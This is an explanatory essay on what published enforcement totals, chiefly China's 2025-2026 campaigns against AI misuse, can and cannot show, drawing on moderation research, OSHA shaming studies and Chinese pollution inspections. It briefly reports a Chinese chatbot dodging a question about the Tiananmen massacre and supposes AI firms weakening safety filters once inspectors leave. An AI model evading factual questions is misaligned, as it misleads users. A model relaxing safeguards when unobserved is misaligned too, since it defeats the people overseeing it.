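# What enforcement tallies can and cannot show about AI safety compliance

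## What do regulators count when they enforce AI rules?

An enforcement tally is a published total of enforcement actions, such as posts deleted, accounts closed or AI products dealt with. Regulators publish these totals to account for their work on artificial intelligence, and news reports often repeat them as a sign of how well the rules are working. The largest examples come from China, where the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), ran campaigns against the misuse of AI in 2025 and 2026 and published totals for the phases of each. Other governments publish similar counts. Australia's online safety regulator, for example, has published a total for the social media accounts that platforms took away from children. How much the public can learn from a total depends on what it includes, and the Chinese statements are detailed enough to examine fairly closely.

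### Outputs and outcomes

Evaluators of public programmes commonly trace an agency's work through four stages: activity, output, outcome and impact. An activity is the work itself, such as inspecting apps or scanning posts. An output is what an enforcement body or firm directly produces through that work, such as a removal or a finished inspection. An outcome is the change in people's exposure, behaviour or injuries that the agency wanted the output to cause. Impact is the long-term change in society that follows if the outcomes last.

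Suppose a regulator wants fewer people to lose money to callers who use AI to clone a relative's voice. The activity is its inspectors' search of the app stores for cloning tools that skip the required consent checks. The output is the 200 tools that the stores then delist. The outcome would be fewer people receiving such calls or paying the callers, and the impact would be that, after some years, people can again trust a familiar voice on the telephone. Each step can succeed without leading to the next. The delisted tools may have had no users, or the fraudsters may have kept their own copies. Fraud could also fall for an unrelated reason, such as banks delaying large transfers.

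An enforcement tally counts an agency's outputs, such as the number of fake videos deleted. Deleting a fake video adds one to the tally whether nobody has watched it or two million people have, though the first deletion changes nobody's exposure and the second comes too late to change much. Outputs are still worth recording, since an agency with no outputs is unlikely to have caused any outcomes. They are also the last step between an agency's work and its results that the agency can count from its own files, which probably explains much of their popularity.

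Inferring outcomes from outputs requires further quantities. A violation is an item, product or act that breaks a stated rule, whether or not anyone detected it. The detection rate is the share of violations that enforcement finds and acts on. Prevalence is the share of all content, views or conversations that break the rule, as estimated from a random sample, so it comes close to measuring exposure. The compliance rate is the share of randomly chosen products or firms that pass a test. The CAC's 2026 statements contain the largest AI tallies but none of these quantities.

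### The campaign totals

The AI campaigns belong to a series that the CAC calls Qinglang (清朗, "clear and bright"). *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Wang, 2025), a brief for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, dates the first Qinglang campaign to 2016 and the next to 2020, with several each year since. Political scientists call this pattern campaign-style enforcement, in which short, intense, centrally ordered efforts interrupt longer periods of weak enforcement. Wininger's *China Launches Special Campaign* reports that the first campaign aimed at AI began on 30 April 2025 and was to run for three months. A four-month successor followed a year later, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

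The table has the CAC's national figures, with the figures of its Shanghai office beside them for comparison.

| Tally | Reported | AI products | Items of content | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National, 2025 first phase | 20 June 2025 | over 3,500 | over 960,000 | over 3,700 |
| Shanghai, 2025 first phase | June 2025 | about 2,700 (agents) | over 820,000 | over 1,400 |
| National, unlabelled AI content | February 2026 | no figure | over 543,000 | 13,421 |
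| National, 2026 first phase | 6 July 2026 | over 14,000 | over 6 million | over 26,000 |
| Shanghai, 2026 first phase | 1 July 2026 | over 14,000 (agents) | over 4.87 million | over 18,000 |
| National, 2026 second phase | 2 September 2026 | over 2,400 (websites and apps) | over 5.61 million | over 49,000 |
| Shanghai, 2026 second phase | 28 July 2026 | no figure | over 1.74 million | over 4,200 |

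The 2025 national row comes from *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua. The 2026 campaign rows come from the regulator's own statements, which Xinhua reprinted in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026) for the first phase and *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026) for the second. The February row comes from TechNode (2026), a news site on Chinese technology, and covers a separate drive against AI content published without a label.

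The rows do not form a time series, because the CAC's targets changed between phases. In the first phase of 2025 it concentrated on face-swapping, voice-cloning and missing labels. In the first phase of 2026 it targeted unregistered models, weak safety filters, data poisoning (planting corrupt material in what a model learns from) and, again, missing labels. The second phase of 2026 focused on what people make with AI, such as false news and impersonations. The product column also varies in what it covers. The figure of 14,000 covers websites, apps and AI agents (bots that a platform offers to the public), but for the second phase the CAC named only websites and apps, followed by "etc." The fall from 14,000 to 2,400 may therefore reflect only the absence of bots from the later count. The CAC described the September figures as cumulative, but they cannot include the first phase, because their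 total of 5.61 million items is smaller than the first phase's 6 million.

The CAC's interpretation of the totals became bolder over time. In June 2025 it claimed "positive progress", according to Jiang's China Daily article *Cyberspace body handles over 3,500 violations involving AI-related products* (2025), and it used the same phrase in July 2026. In September 2026 it wrote that the campaign had "effectively curbed" (有效遏制) the disorder in AI-generated content. The totals support the claim of progress in carrying out the campaign, but they don't show that it curbed the disorder. Every number in the September statement counts something that officials or platforms did, and the CAC gave no figure for how much of this content people encountered before or after the campaign. The English-language account, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), repeated the totals but left out the claim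 that the campaign had curbed the disorder.

### How local offices and platforms build the totals

The CAC itself deletes very little. It chooses the themes and assigns the work to provincial and city offices, which direct the platforms in their territory, and the platforms remove the content. In the first phase of 2026, the Beijing office combined platforms' self-inspections with routine patrols, technical screening and checks of tips, according to the statement in Xinhua. Guangdong added site visits and summoned firms for formal talks. From June 2026, the CAC also ran a channel for public complaints in 14 categories, which are listed in a notice that GMT8 Press translated.

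The division of labour between regulators and platforms is clearest in Shanghai. *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, reports that the city's office told 17 large platforms to review themselves between 13 May and 26 June 2026. *上海深入整治AI应用乱象，严防技术滥用侵害未成年人* (2026), from the news outlet Jiemian, attributes all 1.74 million removals in the second phase to platforms based in the city. So the supervised firms produce most of the raw numbers by which the public might judge the supervision. The CAC gave no rule for combining these numbers in its 2026 statements, so a reader cannot tell whether a video that 50 accounts reposted counts once or 50 times, or whether the total includes removals that platforms would have made anyway through ordinary moderation.

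In June 2025, TechNode reported that platforms in Shanghai had removed more than 820,000 posts and taken down about 2,700 bots. Eight days later, the CAC announced national totals of 960,000 items and 3,500 products. If the national totals include Shanghai's, the city accounted for about 85% of the content and 77% of the products, but only 38% of the accounts. On the same assumption, Shanghai accounted for roughly 80% of the content and 70% of the accounts in the first phase of 2026. Its count of bots alone, over 14,000, equals the rounded national total for all AI products, which would leave almost none for the rest of the country, including Beijing, Guangdong and Zhejiang.

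Shanghai probably accounts for four-fifths of the removals because the CAC assigns each platform to the office of the place where the company is based, not because four-fifths of China's AI misuse takes place there. Shanghai's office supervises Xiaohongshu (a lifestyle and shopping app), the video site Bilibili and the e-commerce group PDD, all of which have users across the country. If Xiaohongshu deletes a post by someone in Sichuan, the deletion counts as Shanghai's. On this reading, the local tallies reflect where companies are based, and a province with few large platforms will report few removals however much harm its residents suffer. The second phase is consistent with this explanation. Shanghai's 4,200 accounts come to under 9% of the national 49,000, and many of the accounts that the CAC named as examples were on Douyin, Kuaishou, Weibo and WeChat, whose owners have their headquarters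 elsewhere. The comparison is rough because Shanghai's count stopped five weeks before the national one.

These shares may be misleading, however. In the 2025 first phase, according to Jiang, platforms in Zhejiang province alone "intercepted and cleared" more than 25.5 million pieces of information and queries, over 26 times the national total for that phase. Zhejiang's figure evidently includes blocked requests, such as a user asking a chatbot for something forbidden, and the national figure evidently does not. Shanghai's 4.87 million items in 2026 also include both removed and blocked content. If the CAC excludes blocked items before it adds up the provinces, Shanghai's true share is smaller than it looks. Either way, nobody outside the regulator can reconcile the local numbers with the national ones, and the Zhejiang and Shanghai figures can't be compared directly because they use different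 units.

### What "dealt with" means

The CAC used three verbs in its July 2026 totals. For the 14,000 products and 26,000 accounts it wrote 处置 (*chuzhi*), to deal with or handle, and for the 6 million items it wrote 清理, to clear out. It used 下架, to take off the shelf, only for 1,300 AI goods on sale and nine open-source datasets, two smaller counts that the table omits. The CAC used 下架 in the same sentence as the 14,000 figure but did not apply it to those products, which suggests that the figure is not a count of delistings.

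Much of the coverage in other languages lost the distinction. MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) put removal in the headline. *Chinas Internetaufsicht zieht Bilanz der KI-Kampagne* (2026), a German report from the state-run portal China.org.cn, described the products as "entfernt" (removed) and the accounts as "gesperrt" (blocked). Reports on the 2025 totals had the same problem. Xinhua's English service described the products as "addressed", but Digital Policy Alert's *Central Cyberspace Affairs Office reports first phase results* described them as "removed", and The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026) described them as "taken down". MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) stayed closer to the original with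 "processed". Jiang's article changed the unit as well as the verb and counted 3,500 violations involving AI products, which is a different quantity if one product can break several rules.

The mistranslation may not matter much for bots in the first phases. Shanghai's office said that its 14,000 bots had gone offline, and if those bots make up most of the national total, "removed" is roughly right. It matters more for websites and apps. In September 2026 the CAC explained that operators who refused to correct their faults faced a warning, a fine, delisting or closure. A warning leaves the product running, and an operator who fixed the fault when asked may have escaped any penalty. China Daily (2026) reported that a set of labelling cases from April 2026 ended in inquiries, correction orders and warnings for the platforms. All of these responses could count as dealing with a product. Some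 are arguably better than removal, since a working filter protects a chatbot's users, who might move to a worse service if it closed. But a combined total doesn't show which of these responses occurred.

Account tallies have the same problem. In 2025, reports variously described the CAC as shutting down, deactivating or handling accounts. In September 2026, the regulator itself switched to a new verb, 查处 (investigate and punish). In its published examples, the regulator adds that platforms acted "according to law and agreement" (依法依约), so some of the 49,000 accounts were presumably penalized under a platform's terms of service and may not have broken any law.

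The things counted vary in size at least as much as the responses vary in severity. A bot on a large platform can consist of a cover image, a short profile and some instructions, and one decision by the platform can delete thousands. In the same weeks of 2025, Shanghai's platforms took down 2,700 bots and the city penalised three AI services for failing to register. Registration is a more serious matter, because Chinese rules require a firm to pass a security assessment and file with the CAC before it offers a generative AI model to the public. According to The Next Web's article, 346 services had done so by March 2025. The three penalties may have done more or less for safety than deleting the 2,700 bots, but they would add only three to a count of products.

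### One total, many offences

China's second-phase total of 5.6 million pieces of unlawful AI content removed combines serious harms with less serious material. The CAC's examples include accounts that invented disaster scenes and rescue footage, used the faces and voices of public figures to sell things, or mass-produced violent cartoons aimed at children. They also include accounts that "magically altered" (魔改) classic novels, among them *Journey to the West*, by giving the heroes new personalities and absurd plots. The CAC also targeted "digital swill", its name for low-grade AI output with muddled logic or harmful values. The first phase similarly counted a service that had not filed its paperwork the same as one whose filters let dangerous material through.

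The regulator did not break down the 5.61 million by category, so the total fits a campaign that removed mostly impersonations as well as one that removed mostly bad fan fiction. A breakdown would take little extra work, because the officials had already sorted their examples into seven classes. Without one, readers could not tell whether a later rise or fall in the total came entirely from the least harmful class.

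Some of the removals may have done harm of their own. Shanghai's office described what it deleted as 违法和不良信息, "unlawful and undesirable information", and "undesirable" can cover speech that no law forbids. *China cracks down on AI-generated false military information* (Jiang, 2026) reported that the CAC penalised accounts in June 2026 for AI-made falsehoods about the military, partly on the ground that they damaged its image. The wider Qinglang series goes much further. A campaign that began in September 2025 targeted "maliciously inciting negative emotions", including excessive pessimism. According to Wang, the criteria were so vague that platforms throttled or deleted posts indiscriminately to be safe.

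On that campaign's first day, Zhang Xuefeng, an education influencer with 65 million followers, lost all his accounts. The authorities gave no reason. Wang thinks the likely cause was that Zhang often talked about how hard it is for graduates to find work. The accounts came back a month later, also without explanation, and in his first livestream Zhang told viewers that every university major had great potential. In a tally of accounts dealt with, Zhang's ban would count as a success. The CAC's AI totals don't list reversals, so a mistaken or political removal stays in the figure even after the platform has undone it.

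The same problem affects AI systems directly, because Chinese regulators treat political conformity as part of model safety. HRIC (2026), from the advocacy group Human Rights in China, cites research that found political requirements in the country's technical standards for generative AI, which count departures from the Party's account of events as a security risk. When the group asked the Chinese model Kimi K3 what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the day of the Tiananmen massacre, the model avoided the question. A chatbot that answered accurately would violate those standards. Taking it offline would add one to the enforcement tally for AI products and deprive its users of accurate information.

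## What can a count of removals prove on its own?

Some of the problems with the Chinese totals come from what they include, and a regulator could fix those. It could separate impersonations from bad fan fiction, leave out warnings and publish a rule for counting reposts. But even if every entry in the tally were a real violation of a sensible rule, the tally would not show whether people were encountering more or less harmful material than before.

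### The removal arithmetic

If a platform has V violations in some period and detects a fraction d of them, it removes R = V × d and leaves up L = V × (1 − d). The tally is R, but the public mostly cares about L, the violations people can still find. Since L = R × (1 − d) ÷ d, calculating L requires d as well as R. A tally of 50,000 removals is consistent with about 5,600 missed violations if d is 90%, or 450,000 if d is 10%.

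Comparing two periods doesn't help, because V and d can both change between them. The table gives an invented example with two versions of the second month.

| Invented case | Violations (V) | Detection rate (d) | Removed (R) | Left up (L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month one | 100,000 | 50% | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Month two, if misuse spreads | 300,000 | 60% | 180,000 | 120,000 |
| Month two, if misuse recedes | 40,000 | 90% | 36,000 | 4,000 |

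The month with the higher removal count is much worse for the public. If misuse spreads, removals more than triple and the detection rate improves, but the number of violations left up more than doubles. If misuse recedes, removals fall by 28% and the number of violations left up falls by 92%.

A tally would be enough if V stayed the same, because L would then equal a constant minus R, and each extra removal would mean one fewer violation. This might be roughly true of a closed archive, but it is a poor assumption for a service where people post every day, partly because enforcement itself changes what they post. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer et al., 2020), a survey by researchers at Facebook, describes how, after a successful sweep, users who broke a rule by accident can stop while determined offenders change their methods to get past the filters.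 As a result, prevalence may rise in the following days, and the survey treats such swings as normal.

Removal counts can also change because the rules do. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that a rise in hate-speech takedowns could come from more hate speech, more moderation or a new policy. In 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, changed its policy and stopped searching proactively for all but the most serious violations. Facebook's removals of hateful content then fell to 3.4 million, the lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta reported in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) that prevalence stayed roughly the same in most problem areas, though Engadget noted small rises in violence and harassment.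 Removals probably fell so far because Meta was looking for less, but someone who saw only the removal figure might have concluded that there was far less hateful content on Facebook.

### Recovering the detection rate from prevalence

The missing quantity, L, can be estimated from prevalence. If N items remain visible and a random sample suggests that a share p of them break the rule, then L is about N × p. With R removals, the detection rate is R ÷ (R + L). Wei and colleagues did this calculation for six Reddit communities, using comments from December 2022. They counted the comments that had disappeared and labelled samples of the visible ones for personal attacks.

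Removal counts adjusted for size don't distinguish r/politics from r/wow, a community about the game World of Warcraft. Moderators had removed 0.77% of comments in r/politics and 0.75% in r/wow. But personal attacks made up 7% of the visible comments in r/politics and 4.25% in r/wow, so the estimated detection rates were about 10% and 15%. In r/legaladvice the estimate reached 84%. These estimates are all upper limits, because the calculation treats every removed comment as a personal attack. The true rate is probably much lower in r/legaladvice, whose moderators also remove many off-topic comments.

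Detection rates can also be low on large platforms. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) estimates that users posted about 225,000 hateful tweets in eight languages on 21 September 2022, before Twitter became X. Three native speakers labelled each tweet in a sample of 540,000, drawn from the 375 million public tweets posted that day. Five months later, 20.4% of the hateful tweets in the sample were no longer online.

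Even that figure overstates how much Twitter removed, because some authors delete their own tweets and hateful tweets had disappeared only slightly more often than the rest. Account suspensions, which are certainly the platform's doing, explain the loss of only 8.6%. Yet in its last transparency report before its sale, covering the second half of 2021, Twitter presented hate speech as one of the categories it acted on most. That could be true even though most hate speech stayed online.

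### Wrongful removals

The formulas so far assume that every removal was correct. Let q be the share of removed posts that broke the rule, so that the platform removed q × R violations. If q is 90% in month one of the invented example, the 50,000 removals include 45,000 violations and 5,000 posts that should have stayed up. Computer scientists call q precision and d recall, and a platform can usually trade one for the other. A classifier gives each post a score, and the platform removes posts that score above some threshold. Lowering the threshold removes more violations and more legitimate posts, and both raise the tally.

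Wei and colleagues built a crude filter that shows how many removals can be mistakes. They took 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which human annotators had marked about 100,000 as toxic, and deleted every comment that contained one of ten keywords. The filter removed 57,000 comments, but only 58% of those were toxic. It therefore deleted about 24,000 harmless comments and left up two-thirds of the toxic ones. The share of visible comments that were toxic fell from 5.9% to 4.1%. The filter still classified almost 95% of comments correctly, because most comments were harmless and it left most of them alone. A filter that removed nothing would have classified about 94% correctly.

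Professional systems do better. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of average precision at the end of the first half of 2026, around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. This implies that about one Facebook removal in eleven was a mistake. If the platforms behind China's second-phase total of 5.61 million items had been equally precise, about 500,000 of those removals would have been wrong even by the platforms' own rules.

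Appeals offer a partial check that needs no sampling. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), written by three Meta employees, treats each successful appeal as the platform's admission that a removal was wrong. People who appeal are not typical of everyone whose posts are removed, so one cannot estimate the overall error rate from their appeals, but the successful ones still set a minimum on the number of wrongful removals. In the paper's hypothetical example, a platform removes a million items and reverses 47,000 of those decisions. Its error rate is at least 4.7%, so it has broken any promise to keep errors below 3%. That conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were not real admissions of error, for instance because the platform restored posts out of goodwill.

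A similar argument works for misses. If a platform leaves an item up, then removes it under the same rule and on the same evidence after a user reports it, the platform has conceded a miss. With a million removals and 140,000 such misses, the detection rate is at most about 88%, provided that the million includes every removal of violating content in that category.

Agarwal and colleagues did not test their theory on real records. Their bounds also work in only one direction, because few reversals could mean either that the platform makes few errors or that it rejects most appeals. A regulator that rewarded low reversal counts would therefore encourage platforms to stop granting reversals. In its reporting template, the European Union now asks large platforms for the accuracy, precision and recall of their automated removals, but it doesn't make them commit to a target in advance, so there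 may be no commitment to check against the appeals record.

Removals can also do harm when the platform applies its rule correctly. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (Habibi, Hovy and Schwarz, 2024) simulated deleting toxic posts from a sample of 5 million American political tweets and measured how far the range of subjects and opinions shifted. The shift was about as large as if 4 randomly chosen topics out of the 67 in the sample had been deleted. Deleting individual tweets at random caused no such shift. This happens because people discuss some subjects more angrily than others, so a rule against toxic language removes more posts about those subjects. Whether the shift is acceptable is a political judgement, but a removal total doesn't show that it occurred.

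### Copies, severity and views

Suppose someone uploads the same fake video every morning for 30 days, and a platform removes it every evening. The platform reports 30 removals, although the video was available every day. A competitor that removes the video once, then recognises and blocks each new upload, reports one removal. The better method produces the smaller tally, unless blocked uploads also count, as they apparently do in some Chinese provincial offices' tallies.

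A tally also doesn't reflect how serious each item was or how many people had already seen it. Halevy and colleagues therefore prefer to measure prevalence by views, which they call the prevalence of bad experiences, and suggest weighting it by severity. Two hypothetical platforms could have the same tally of 1,000 removed posts, each of which would otherwise have reached 10,000 people, but prevent very different amounts of exposure. A platform that removes each post after 100 views prevents 99% of the exposure, while one that removes each post after 9,000 views prevents 10%.

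Tonneau and colleagues found no sign that Twitter dealt with the worst and most popular hateful material first. If it had, a tally of removals would understate their benefit. Violent hate was no more likely to disappear than other hate, and the hateful tweets that attracted the most engagement in their first ten minutes were, if anything, less likely to disappear. Hateful tweets are rare even in a sample of this size, however, so the tests on severity could have missed a modest preference for removing violent tweets.

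### What a tally does support

A tally does show that somebody acted, which matters when the complaint is that a regulator or platform does nothing. It also gives a lower bound on the number of violations. If classification is sound, R removals at precision q mean there were at least q × R violations, so a company that reports 36,000 removals at 90% precision cannot also claim that its service has no more than a few thousand violations. The true number may be far higher, but the lower bound becomes firmer as precision improves.

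Tallies also reflect workload. Halevy and colleagues include the number of automatic deletions among their metrics because each deletion saves a human reviewer time. A regulator can use removals per month to help estimate how many staff a task needs, or to help judge whether a platform's complaint desk is about to be overwhelmed.

Finally, a tally can rest on a record that outsiders can check. The EU has gone furthest here with the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms, which requires platforms to file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. Each statement gives the grounds for a decision, what it targeted and how the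 platform reached it, so outsiders can break the total down by category, measure delays and look for gaps. For example, Facebook and Instagram filed nothing for two days at the end of July and then caught up.

The statements in the database contain only metadata and do not identify the post concerned, so a researcher can check whether the records are complete and consistent but not whether any particular removal was right. Trujillo and colleagues found problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness at all eight platforms, and some platforms gave the database information that differed from their own periodic reports. To audit a tally case by case, an auditor whom both sides trust would need access to at least a sample of the removed items. The Chinese regulator's statements offer less than the EU database, giving only totals and a handful of examples.

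### Does publicity deter others?

The best argument for publishing totals is that visible enforcement deters people who have not been caught. If so, publishing a tally could reduce harm even if the tally measures harm badly. The most careful evidence for the general idea comes from American workplaces.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects under 1% of workplaces in a year. In 2009 it began to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to a penalty above a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions and $45,000 in others. The releases named the employer, described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff as a natural experiment. A workplace with a penalty just above the cutoff is much like one with a penalty just below it, except that the first is more likely to appear in the newspaper.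 OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers couldn't aim to stay under it.

Johnson then looked at later inspections of other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Where the original penalty fell just above the cutoff, inspectors found about 0.45 fewer violations per inspection at these neighbouring workplaces over the next three years. OSHA applied its rule loosely, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release itself, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection, which is a 73% fall from the comparison group's average of 2.4. Serious accidents also fell. Neighbours of the workplaces just above the cutoff had about half as many inspections prompted by a death or by the hospitalisation of three or more workers. Johnson's working paper, *Regulation by Shaming* (2017), describes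 the full method.

*How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (Insurance Journal, 2020) reports that the effect shrank with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and about 30% within fifty. Johnson's published estimate is that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match one press release. The working paper put the figure at 40 or more, apparently because it counted only workplaces within five kilometres. By either estimate, publicity looks much less expensive than inspections.

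Johnson's results give little reason to expect the same effect from a total that names no firm. Workplaces in other industries did not respond, however close they were. Nor did workplaces where unions were weak, which suggests that employers feared what their own workers would do with the news. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, adds that Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations. OSHA's former director had also heard from company lawyers that their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine. None of these pressures can affect a company whose product is only counted among 14,000 unnamed ones.

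An anonymous total might still deter violations if it persuaded firms that the regulator was likely to catch them. Johnson tested whether OSHA's press releases worked this way and found little sign of it. In a small sample, the publicised workplaces improved more than others that had paid nearly the same penalty, although both groups knew equally well that OSHA enforces its rules. In a second test, neighbours improved at least as much on safety standards the press release had not mentioned as on those it had, so they were not just reacting to OSHA's current priorities. This second test is weak, because a manager with a general fear of inspectors would also fix everything.

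Other research does support the idea that a regulator's reputation matters. Johnson cites a 2005 study by Shimshack and Ward, which found that environmental inspections ending in a fine lowered the violation rate across a whole American state, while inspections without a fine had no detectable effect. A published total of fines might therefore deter more than a total that mixes fines with warnings. But firms need the detection rate to know their chance of being caught, and a total of removals doesn't reveal that rate to them or to the public. "Over 14,000 products" could be nearly all of the offending products in China or a small fraction of them.

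The Chinese regulator names some accounts and services beside its totals, and any deterrence of the kind Johnson measured would more plausibly come from those examples than from the totals. It would probably work better on established AI companies, which have customers and staff to lose, than on people who run anonymous accounts and can open new ones. Deterrence would also be hard to see in the totals, because it lowers V, and removals then fall if the detection rate is unchanged. Johnson could detect it only by looking at injuries and at inspections that OSHA had planned for unrelated reasons.

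## What happens after a Chinese enforcement campaign ends?

Deterrence does much more good if it lasts. Suppose an AI company tightens its chatbot's filters for the four months of a campaign and loosens them in the fifth. It would look the same as a reformed company in any total the regulator published at the end of the campaign. Telling the two apart requires measurements after the inspectors leave. Researchers have done this for air pollution in China, where automatic monitors ran before, during and after a series of national inspections.

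### How a campaign works

Van Rooij (2016), in *The Campaign Enforcement Style*, describes how campaign-style enforcement developed in China over three decades. In the long weak periods between campaigns, agencies inspect rarely, punish lightly and give regulated firms considerable influence. During a campaign, they inspect often and punish severely, central authorities watch the local enforcers, and firms lose much of their influence. Political leaders control the campaigns and tend to choose prominent targets, sometimes after a scandal. Van Rooij also finds campaigns in Western law enforcement. *Cadre Rotation and Campaign Mobilization in China's Anticorruption Enforcement* similarly describes anticorruption drives that begin unpredictably, bring harsh punishment and then gradually fade.

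China's central environmental inspections, which ran from December 2015 to late 2017, are an example of the mechanism. In July 2015, after several episodes of severe smog, a high-level central reform commission announced that inspection teams would go to the provinces. The teams drew staff from the Ministry of Environmental Protection and the Communist Party's General Office, and some also took journalists along. Each team stayed in a province for about a month, and afterwards every city government had 30 days to submit a plan for correcting the faults the team had found. The inspectors published their results on official websites and in local newspapers. After they left, enforcement returned to the cities' environmental bureaus, which depended on the city governments for their budgets. Those governments depended on local factories for revenue and jobs.

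Enforcement campaigns favour results that officials can count. When a campaign lasts only a few weeks, officials need results to report within that time, and they can report a fine or closure as soon as it is signed. Cleaner air may take longer to appear and may have other causes. Staff from several agencies also need a common measure, and actions taken are the easiest to add up. Local officials who must prove their effort to their superiors have an interest in large numbers. Once the team disperses, it may be nobody's job to go back and check whether the improvements lasted.

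By the end of the first round, the inspectors had investigated more than 135,000 complaints, punished over 29,000 companies and imposed fines of 1.4 billion yuan (about $224 million). The authorities had detained 1,527 people and held almost 18,000 officials accountable. These totals have the same weaknesses as the CAC's AI totals, but there was also an independent record of air pollution.

### What happened at the power plants

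Karplus and Wu (2020), in *Crackdowns in Hierarchies*, used that record to test whether the inspections had cleaned up coal-fired power plants. They took hourly sulphur dioxide readings from May 2014 to May 2018 from the public monitor nearest to each of 973 plants, in 89 cities across six provinces. The central government inspected every province, in five rounds, and the order had little to do with how polluted each province was. In each round, plants in cities that were not under inspection could therefore serve as a comparison group. Karplus and Wu weighted these plants to match the inspected ones, on average, in age, ownership, earlier pollution and several other respects.

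While the inspectors were present, sulphur dioxide near the plants fell by about 22–24% (25–27 log points in the paper). The fall was about as large as the reduction a recent national emission standard had required.

Pollution returned after the inspectors left. Karplus and Wu write in their introduction that this took two to three months, and nationwide, average readings in inspected cities matched those in other cities again about eight weeks after the inspections. The regressions for power plants suggest a slower return, with some of the reduction lasting several months and none left by 24 to 36 weeks.

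The plants could revert so easily because they had made few permanent changes. About 80% of them already had a scrubber, a device that removes nearly all the sulphur dioxide from exhaust gas. By one estimate, running a scrubber costs about a quarter of a generator's profit margin, so a plant saves money by leaving it off. During the inspections, plants apparently switched their scrubbers on. They also produced a little less electricity. Nitrogen oxide emissions, which Karplus and Wu used as a proxy for output, fell by 3–7% during the inspections and then ran 3–6% above their earlier level for nearly six months, probably because some plants had postponed production until the inspectors left.

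State-owned plants that answer to a provincial or national authority reverted first. These plants outrank the city officials who are supposed to supervise them day to day. They had cleaned up as much as the other plants during the inspections, so the difference appeared only when supervision returned to the city. Within this group, plants with scrubbers reverted fastest, while emissions stayed low at those without. Private plants with scrubbers also reverted sharply, but state-owned plants that answer to the city showed no significant effect of this kind.

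The plants with the best equipment relapsed most. Karplus and Wu suggest that officials treated an installed scrubber as a sign of good performance, since it is hard to see from outside whether one is running. AI inspectors could make the same mistake. If they check that a company has registered its model and documented its safety filter, but don't test the chatbot, the company can weaken the filter later with little risk of being caught.

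*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (2019), Karplus and Wu's earlier version of the study, considers why the plants had polluted. Managers might not have known that pollution mattered or how to reduce it, or they might have had too little incentive to do so. If they had lacked only knowledge, they would have stayed clean once the inspections had taught them what to do, so the relapse suggests that incentives were the problem. The paper also examines public complaints, which the teams collected through hotlines, mailboxes and social media. People did not complain more about plants that had been dirtier to begin with. Plants that attracted complaints cleaned up more during the inspections, but they also reverted faster. These findings are a reason not to expect too much from the complaints channel that the CAC opened during its 2026 AI campaign.

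The central ministry had access to the monitors' readings, so it could have seen the relapse. Karplus and Wu suggest several reasons it ran the campaign anyway. It may have been hard to punish firms directly without intruding on local authority, or the centre may have wanted information about local problems. Central leaders may also have wanted to show effort and direct blame at local officials. If so, the tally of punished companies would have been useful to them whether or not the air improved.

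A simple comparison of years would not have shown any of this. Sulphur dioxide near the plants declined gradually between 2015 and 2018, probably because of stricter national emission standards. Karplus and Wu found no sign that the inspections had contributed to the decline, but anyone who saw it alongside the figure of 29,000 punished companies could easily have credited the inspections.

### Can the effects last longer?

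Shen, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, studied the same inspections and reached a more favourable conclusion. They argue that a firm can assume the danger has passed after a one-off campaign, but a regularised campaign returns in waves, so the firm has to consider the next one even between waves. China's central government said after the first round that the inspections would recur, and a second round took place between 2019 and 2022.

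Shen and colleagues studied firms powerful enough to ignore the local regulator. Their example is Laoganma, a popular chilli sauce maker and an important taxpayer in the city of Guiyang. The city government had paid for the company's pollution control and signed a contract limiting enforcement by its own environmental bureau. Over three days in April 2017, central inspectors received 19 complaints about greasy fumes from the company's plants. They interviewed the company four times that year, and it reportedly solved the problem with new technology and by relocating a factory, which is much harder to undo than switching on a scrubber.

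To see whether the pattern was general, Shen, Wang and Zhang counted how often firms in six heavy industries broke daily limits on three air pollutants in a 2023 working paper. They used data from monitors on the firms' own smokestacks, with 16,870 firm-year observations from 2014 to 2018. Before the inspections, firms that produced a larger share of their city's industrial output broke the limits more often than other firms. This gap was widest in cities where a few firms dominated and in the first two years of a local party secretary's term. It narrowed from 2016 onwards and was statistically insignificant by 2018.

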